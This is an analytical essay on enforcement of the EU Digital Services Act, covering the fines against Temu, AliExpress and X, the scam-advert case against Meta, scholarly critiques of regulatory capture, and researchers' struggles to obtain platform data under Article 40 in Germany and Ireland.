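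The Commission had an independent organisation go mystery shopping on Temu to find out how large the risk was. A very high percentage of the chargers it bought failed basic safety tests. Many baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had parts that could come off and suffocate a child. Temu had seriously underestimated how often its customers would come across such products. Temu said it disagreed with the decision, Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*.

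AliExpress had similarly misjudged its own defences. According to *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros*, it didn't properly assess whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products, and it overestimated how well its detection system worked. The company called the fine disproportionate. It plans to appeal, according to Oelofse's *AliExpress hit with record EU fine* (2026). It had until 20 October to submit an action plan, according to MLex's *AliExpress gets record €550m EU fine for failures on illegal, counterfeit goods* (2026).

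Both fines for poor risk assessment went to online shops, Temu and AliExpress, whereas Stockmann's argument is mainly about social media. This may be partly because a tester can buy a charger and see whether it catches fire, while it is much harder to prove that a video feed made a teenager ill. TikTok called the February findings on addictive design "categorically false". Temu and AliExpress are also Chinese, so fining them doesn't provoke the US government. Two cases are too few to show whether the companies were fined because the harm was easier to prove or because the political risk was lower.

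The case against Meta over scam advertisements may be the first big test of the risk duties on a social network. The European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), reports that millions of these adverts produced billions of views in the EU. Some used AI to make public figures appear to recommend an investment. Meta identified the risk in its first four annual reports, but it remained largely unchanged. The reports support Stockmann's case in one respect, because without them it would be harder to show that Meta had known about the problem for years. But the reporting requirement did not get Meta to solve the problem in that time.

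None of the three fines was for a breach of the audit duty. The Commission listed its main evidence against Temu, including the company's own reports and answers to questions, information from third parties and public authorities, and the test purchases. It did not mention an audit report. The list was not complete, but the auditors don't seem to have played a major role.

Risk assessment should also prevent harm before anyone has to prove it. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask its AI chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. She argues that if the EU can't enforce the risk duties here, where nobody defends the material, it has little hope of enforcing them against harms that people disagree about.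 The Commission's investigation will show whether the Commission can punish a company for releasing a feature without thinking hard enough about how people could misuse it.

### Whether the DSA strengthens the companies it regulates

Several scholars doubt that the DSA constrains the largest companies as much as Stockmann hopes. In *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance*, Kausche and Weiss argue that the law confirmed these companies as the gatekeepers of the internet. They traced how Google and Meta influenced the law between 2020 and 2022, using 214 documents that included records of lobbying meetings and negotiations. At the start, many politicians wanted to make platforms legally liable. The companies presented themselves as neutral and indispensable, and the debate shifted from liability to a vaguer idea of responsibility.

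Kausche and Weiss think that, as a result, platforms help make the rules and do most of the enforcing. The company's terms of use remain the rules that matter most to an ordinary user. Kausche and Weiss call this a weak form of regulatory capture, meaning the law improves on what came before but serves platforms better than the public. They also expect shared regulation to shift towards the side that carries it out, because that side has the technical knowledge.

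Stockmann could accept most of this description, since a process-based approach leaves the first steps to the company. She disagrees with Kausche and Weiss mainly about whether public authorities can correct a company that does those steps badly. The Temu and AliExpress decisions count against Kausche and Weiss on this point, because the Commission gathered its own evidence and rejected both companies' assessments. It has not yet done so in a final decision against Google or Meta, the companies Kausche and Weiss studied.

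Another problem with the complaint about liability is that a company liable for every harmful post it misses has a strong reason to filter more strictly, at the expense of harmless posts. Keeping liability out of the law therefore protected both Google and Meta and users who post lawful content.

Falkner reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. She collected 664 policy demands from 280 articles published by two specialist news services between 2019 and 2022, and compared them with the final DSA. She focused on the four most disputed issues: tracking and profiling users, whether platforms should be liable as publishers, duties concerning illegal content, and duties concerning harmful content. When politicians could choose between stronger and weaker rules, they consistently chose what the platforms preferred. She concludes that the EU doesn't live up to Bradford's description of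 it as "rights-driven".

Most evaluations of EU laws compare the final text with the Commission's proposal. Falkner avoided this because the proposal had already left out some of the more ambitious ideas. Her standard is better for showing what the EU turned down, but it makes any compromise look weak, since campaigners and companies both ask for more than they expect to get. She also treats the interests of platforms and citizens as opposites, which she admits isn't always true. They may overlap on the question of liability.

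Her finding about tracking is harder for Stockmann to answer, because the DSA left targeted advertising largely in place. The preliminary findings on addictive design suggest that the Commission may try to regulate the business model through the risk duties. If TikTok has to change its endless scroll, it will probably lose some viewing time and therefore some advertising. But this approach is slow and uncertain, and a direct rule could have done the same thing in 2022.

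### Who decides what counts as a risk

Rachel Griffin, a legal scholar, raises a more basic objection in *Public and Private Power in Social Media Governance*. She argues that giving outsiders more transparency and consultation will probably make participation more unequal, because some groups have far more money and influence than others. She also objects to holding platforms to the legal principles that bind states. Those principles restrain governments that voters have presumably elected, and applying them to a company implicitly accepts its enormous power as long as it behaves correctly.

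Griffin wants democratic control over the market itself. This would mean legal limits on surveillance advertising, less concentrated ownership, and public or non-commercial online services.

*The Politics of Risk* makes a similar criticism of the DSA. Someone has to decide what counts as harm to civic discourse, and people with different politics will decide differently, even though the word "risk" sounds technical. Auditors, consultants, academics and established campaign groups make most of these decisions, and they tend to favour definitions they can all accept. For example, experts and officials came to treat disinformation as one of the main risks, although Articles 34 and 35 never mention it and researchers still disagree about how common it is and how much it changes people's views.

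Stockmann says the process-based approach strengthens the participation of companies, society and the state. The critics are probably right that it doesn't strengthen all three equally. Ordinary people do have some influence, since complaints that reached the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators became part of the scam case against Meta. A complaint can draw attention to a risk already on the list, but it gives the complainant no say over which risks are listed or who owns the platform. Griffin's reforms would address that, and the EU could adopt them while keeping risk assessments.

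### The censorship charge

Other critics say the DSA gives the state too much power. Right-wing populists in Europe and the United States attack it as a censorship law that suppresses lawful opinions, according to the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. In its July 2026 reply, *Between accusations of censorship and platform power*, HIIG argues that many of these attacks misrepresent the law. European courts and authorities have to balance free speech against other rights, which is very different from what censors do in China or Iran. HIIG sees the DSA as protecting free expression from the unchecked power of private companies.

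The fines so far give the charge little support. In X's case, regulators objected that the blue checkmarks were deceptive and could expose users to scams, as Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge. The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine* quotes an American official who accused the Commission of extending its authority to companies outside its jurisdiction. That complaint is about who may regulate X, and would apply equally to a product safety rule. The Commission approved X's plan for complying with the decision, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

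The DSA also lists freedom of expression among the rights that a platform must consider, so a company that deletes too much runs a legal risk as well. But officials can pressure companies without issuing a decision. At the start of the war in Gaza, Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, publicly urged platforms to remove more disinformation and Hamas-related content. *The Politics of Risk* reports sharp criticism from civil society groups, and reportedly from the Commission's own staff, who feared that he was encouraging companies to suppress politically objectionable posts. Breton publicly ignored Stockmann's distinction between procedures and posts, which should prevent this danger.

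Even a properly conducted case can affect lawful speech. If TikTok changes its feed to protect teenagers from rabbit holes, it will show fewer videos about sadness and isolation. Some of those videos come from people describing their own depression. They have broken no law, and they may never learn why fewer people see their videos.

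## Germany and Ireland: researchers' access to platform data

The European Commission could check Temu's risk assessment by buying a product there, such as a charger, but an outsider can't check TikTok's without knowing what the feed showed to millions of teenagers. Only TikTok has those records, and Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers a legal way to ask for them.

In *Implementing Data Access of the Digital Services Act* (April 2023), Darius and Stockmann called researchers' right to platform data "perhaps the most powerful instrument for oversight". They expected the act's audits to be narrow, whereas researchers would get their data independently and could study platforms' effects on society. A legal right is also harder to withdraw than access a company grants voluntarily. After Musk's takeover, for example, Twitter had announced that it would close its research API, through which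 researchers' software collected posts.

Darius and Stockmann also cite a poll of 82 experts at a Hertie School workshop in February 2021. Asked for the most powerful way to enforce oversight of large platforms, 35 chose data access, 25 audits, 9 fines and 5 risk assessment, while 8 gave other answers. The poll took place before the law existed, and people who attend a research workshop probably value data more than most. Data access also does not penalize platforms by itself. If a researcher shows that a feed harms children, the Commission still has to read the study and act on it.

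### Public and internal data

Article 40 offers two routes.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Posts by parties and politicians | Which posts each group of users saw |
| Who can apply | Researchers with or without an institution | Vetted researchers at a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | The coordinator in the platform's home country |

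Researchers studying TikTok's "rabbit holes" could use public data to count videos about sadness and see how often people watched them. They would need internal data to find out whether the same 14-year-olds were seeing one after another. Germany's coordinator suggests a similar question, about what social media feeds show to children and young people, in the Bundesnetzagentur's *Stronger enforcement of the Digital Services Act through data access* (2025).

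The internal route has much stricter requirements. Applicants must study a systemic risk, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a talk that they also need a data management plan and a data protection impact assessment, must meet certain security standards, and have to apply separately for each platform they want to compare (reported in Bruns 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

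### From researcher to coordinator to platform

In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), a research team describes its attempt to get data from TikTok. Two members had already taken part in a data access pilot at the European Research Council, so they knew the procedure better than most. The team applied to the Dutch coordinator in late October 2025, on the day the EU's application portal opened.

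The coordinator in a researcher's home country makes an initial assessment and forwards the application to the coordinator in the country where the platform has its European headquarters. For TikTok, this is Ireland's media regulator, which makes the final decision. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, researchers can also apply directly to the Irish regulator, but it encourages those in the EU to apply through their home coordinator first because it expects many applications.

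On 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, the Irish regulator told the team that its application had failed five of the seven criteria. The law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* mentions that the regulator published guidance on the process that same month. The team had therefore written its application without this guidance. One refusal isn't enough to tell whether the regulator was too strict or the application too weak.

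If the regulator had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a formal request for the data. Article 40 gives a company 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if handing them over would endanger the security of its service or its trade secrets.

### What the 2023 brief recommended

The DSA gives researchers the fairly narrow job of providing information about risks and helping to evaluate policy. Darius and Stockmann wanted a broader role for them, which also includes teaching future agency and company staff, advising policymakers, watching for lobbying and harmful policies, and suggesting new solutions. Darius and Stockmann call this arrangement "co-production", political economist Elinor Ostrom's term for public services that people outside the responsible organisation help to produce.

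Their first recommendation was to bring research into policymaking. Agencies often lack the staff to find and read academic studies, so Darius and Stockmann wanted coordinators to have people for this work. Officials could also use the EU's list of vetted researchers to find people to invite to workshops or allow to observe audits.

Darius and Stockmann also asked for institutions that respond quickly. The EU deliberately kept the DSA vague so that the law could keep up with technology, but this only helps if officials can decide quickly what it means in a new case. They were worried because 22 of the 27 member states had missed the deadline for naming authorities under the EU's rules on terrorist content. Their warning was justified, as the detailed rules on internal data took effect on 29 October 2025, three years after the EU passed the DSA.

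Darius and Stockmann's third recommendation was that coordinators across the EU have comparable capacity, because a platform could otherwise move its headquarters to a country that enforces the law less strictly. They wanted Ireland's coordinator to have more capacity than average, because most of the largest platforms are based there. The danger of companies choosing their regulator is greater for access to internal data, which the coordinator in the company's chosen country grants, than for the risk duties, which only the Commission enforces against these platforms.

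### Researchers as intermediaries

Stockmann and Darius (2026), in *Governing Digital Platforms*, studied how this cooperation developed and what forms of "intermediation" emerge as authorities put data access into effect. An intermediary stands between regulator and platform and helps carry out the rules. Stockmann and Darius looked at groups from society in this role, whereas earlier research had concentrated on technology companies. They compared two key countries, Germany and Ireland, using semi-structured interviews, which combine prepared questions with follow-ups to unexpected answers. They concluded that regulators in both countries rely on researchers to strengthen their own capacity.

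In 2025 the German coordinator forwarded 255 complaints about online services to other member states, and 237 of them went to Ireland, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Activity report 2025* (2026). Researchers in Germany also usually need data from companies based elsewhere, so the German coordinator's role is to help them improve an application and give a first opinion, in close consultation with the data protection authorities. The Irish regulator has to make the final decision and then demand the data from the company. If both regulators rely on researchers despite their different roles, the reason is probably not specific to one country.

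The German report supports the finding. It lists many meetings with universities and non-profit organisations, and describes a new discussion series, held every two months, for researchers, companies and campaigners. Four of the meetings between March and May 2025 involved the Hertie School, two with Columbia University and two with other researchers who wanted access to data. Stockmann's own school therefore works with the German regulator. This presumably helps her find people to interview and understand what they tell her, but it also gives her a stake in the conclusion that such cooperation matters.

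Interviews are a good way to learn how officials and researchers work together, because much of this work happens in conversations that leave no public record. They are less useful for finding out whether the cooperation improves oversight. Officials like to appear open to outside advice, and researchers like to think that officials listen to them, so both may overstate the value of working together. Testing the effect would require comparing regulators' decisions made with and without researchers' help. We also can't learn much about a small coordinator with few platforms and few researchers by studying two countries that matter this much to the system.

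### Internal data: applications without approvals

The German coordinator received eight applications for internal data in 2025. Applicants withdrew six because they could get what they needed more easily through the public route. One team withdrew, revised and resubmitted its application, which the coordinator forwarded to the platform's home country on 29 December.

MLex's *Researchers' data access discussed with big tech at European Commission meeting* (2026) reports that 49 researchers across the EU had used the mechanism by May 2026, mostly to study illegal content, advertising transparency and the risks of AI. The Commission and several coordinators met the platforms on 19 May to help launch the first data requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, nearly eleven months after the rules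 took effect, Weller said that coordinators had not approved any applications.

One reason is that applicants have to describe data they have never seen. In *The Great Data Standoff*, Goanta and colleagues (2025) write that platforms expect precise requests, but researchers can't know everything that the platforms store. They add that nobody is sure what counts as a systemic risk. Seiling and colleagues describe the same problem in the Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (2025), and note that researchers are also responsible for strict legal and technical measures to protect the data. They see Ireland's position as a possible bottleneck and want governments to fund the coordinators properly and protect their independence.

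Platforms have to publish catalogues of their data, which should make it easier to write a request. Weller called the existing catalogues "underdeveloped and highly superficial". Under the Commission's detailed rules, published on EUR-Lex, a catalogue doesn't have to be complete. Researchers may ask for data that it leaves out, but they have to guess what that data is.

### Public data: refusals, a fine and a court order

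Researchers have had more success with public data, though this varies by platform. According to a 2026 post on Bruns's Snurblog, X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* reports that some platforms took more than 200 days to reply. Researchers who got access often found the data incomplete or inaccurate when they compared it with data they had scraped (copied automatically from the platform's public pages). X, YouTube, Meta and TikTok prohibit scraping in their terms of service, so researchers may break a company's rules by checking its data this way.

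The Commission has enforced this part of Article 40, fining X in December 2025 partly for inadequate access to public data. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* explains that, under the decision, a platform may not use fees to restrict researchers' access, reject researchers only because they have no institutional affiliation, or exclude them because they live outside the EU. In 2025 the Commission also reached preliminary findings against Facebook, Instagram and TikTok over data access, and made AliExpress's commitments on data access binding.

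Researchers have also gone to court. X refused to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation, public data to study foreign interference and bot networks before the Hungarian election. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that on 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered the company to provide the data through its API until 30 June, without a limit on quantity. Hausfeld, a law firm that represented the organisation, says in *Data access under the DSA* that researchers based in Germany can now enforce an individual right to data in German courts.

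If other courts agree, researchers won't have to wait for the Commission or the Irish regulator when a platform refuses to share public data. Whether they will agree is uncertain because, as Peers notes, EU case law has not clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA. The ruling also doesn't help a team that needs internal data, since the coordinator has to approve its application first.

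### Who does the work, and who pays for it

Darius and Stockmann expected researchers both to help produce a public service and to benefit from it. So far, applicants for internal data have done a lot of unpaid legal and technical work and received no data. *Digital Platform Governance at a Crossroads* (Das, Piddo and Ancel, 2026) summarises a 2025 conference of Columbia University and the Hertie School. It states that platforms still have "unilateral control" over which data become visible.

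The regulators are short of people too. Germany's draft law to implement the DSA estimated that the coordinator would need about 71 specialist posts. At the end of 2025 it had 34 posts and had filled 30. The federal data protection commissioner used about 0.6 of a post for all work on the DSA. Researchers may therefore be doing work that the government would otherwise have to pay for, although the German coordinator does finance some studies. "Trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first, similarly complain of a lack of funding. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) used this complaint as the title of their study of these organisations, *There is literally zero funding*.

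Close cooperation can also make researchers less independent. In the DSA Observatory's *Workshop Report*, one researcher compared an application for data to a grant proposal, which people write to suit the reviewer's priorities. Regulators are supposed to treat all valid applications equally, but researchers who need their approval may still avoid awkward subjects. They may also hesitate to criticise the regulators, which conflicts with the watchdog role Darius and Stockmann gave researchers. Regulators don't listen to everyone equally either. An interview study from the DSA Observatory (2026) found that some groups lack connections in Brussels, while others are heard less because their concerns don't match the regulators' priorities.

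Scraping data can carry serious legal risks. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for millions of dollars in the United States after the organisation used scraped data to document hate speech (Verfassungsblog, 2025). Many small organisations can't afford such a case, though a large university might.

Stockmann anticipated part of this criticism. She and Darius wanted researchers to add to the coordinators' capacity, not replace it, and they relied on the law's requirements to keep both sides independent. They also mention "proactive support for researchers" as good practice in financial and environmental regulation. But none of their three recommendations includes money or legal protection for researchers. In the commentary *Research opportunities and challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot with the Commission and coordinators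 recommend funding an independent research infrastructure. Such funding would fill much of the gap in Stockmann's proposal, as long as the regulators who approve data access applications don't also decide who gets the money.
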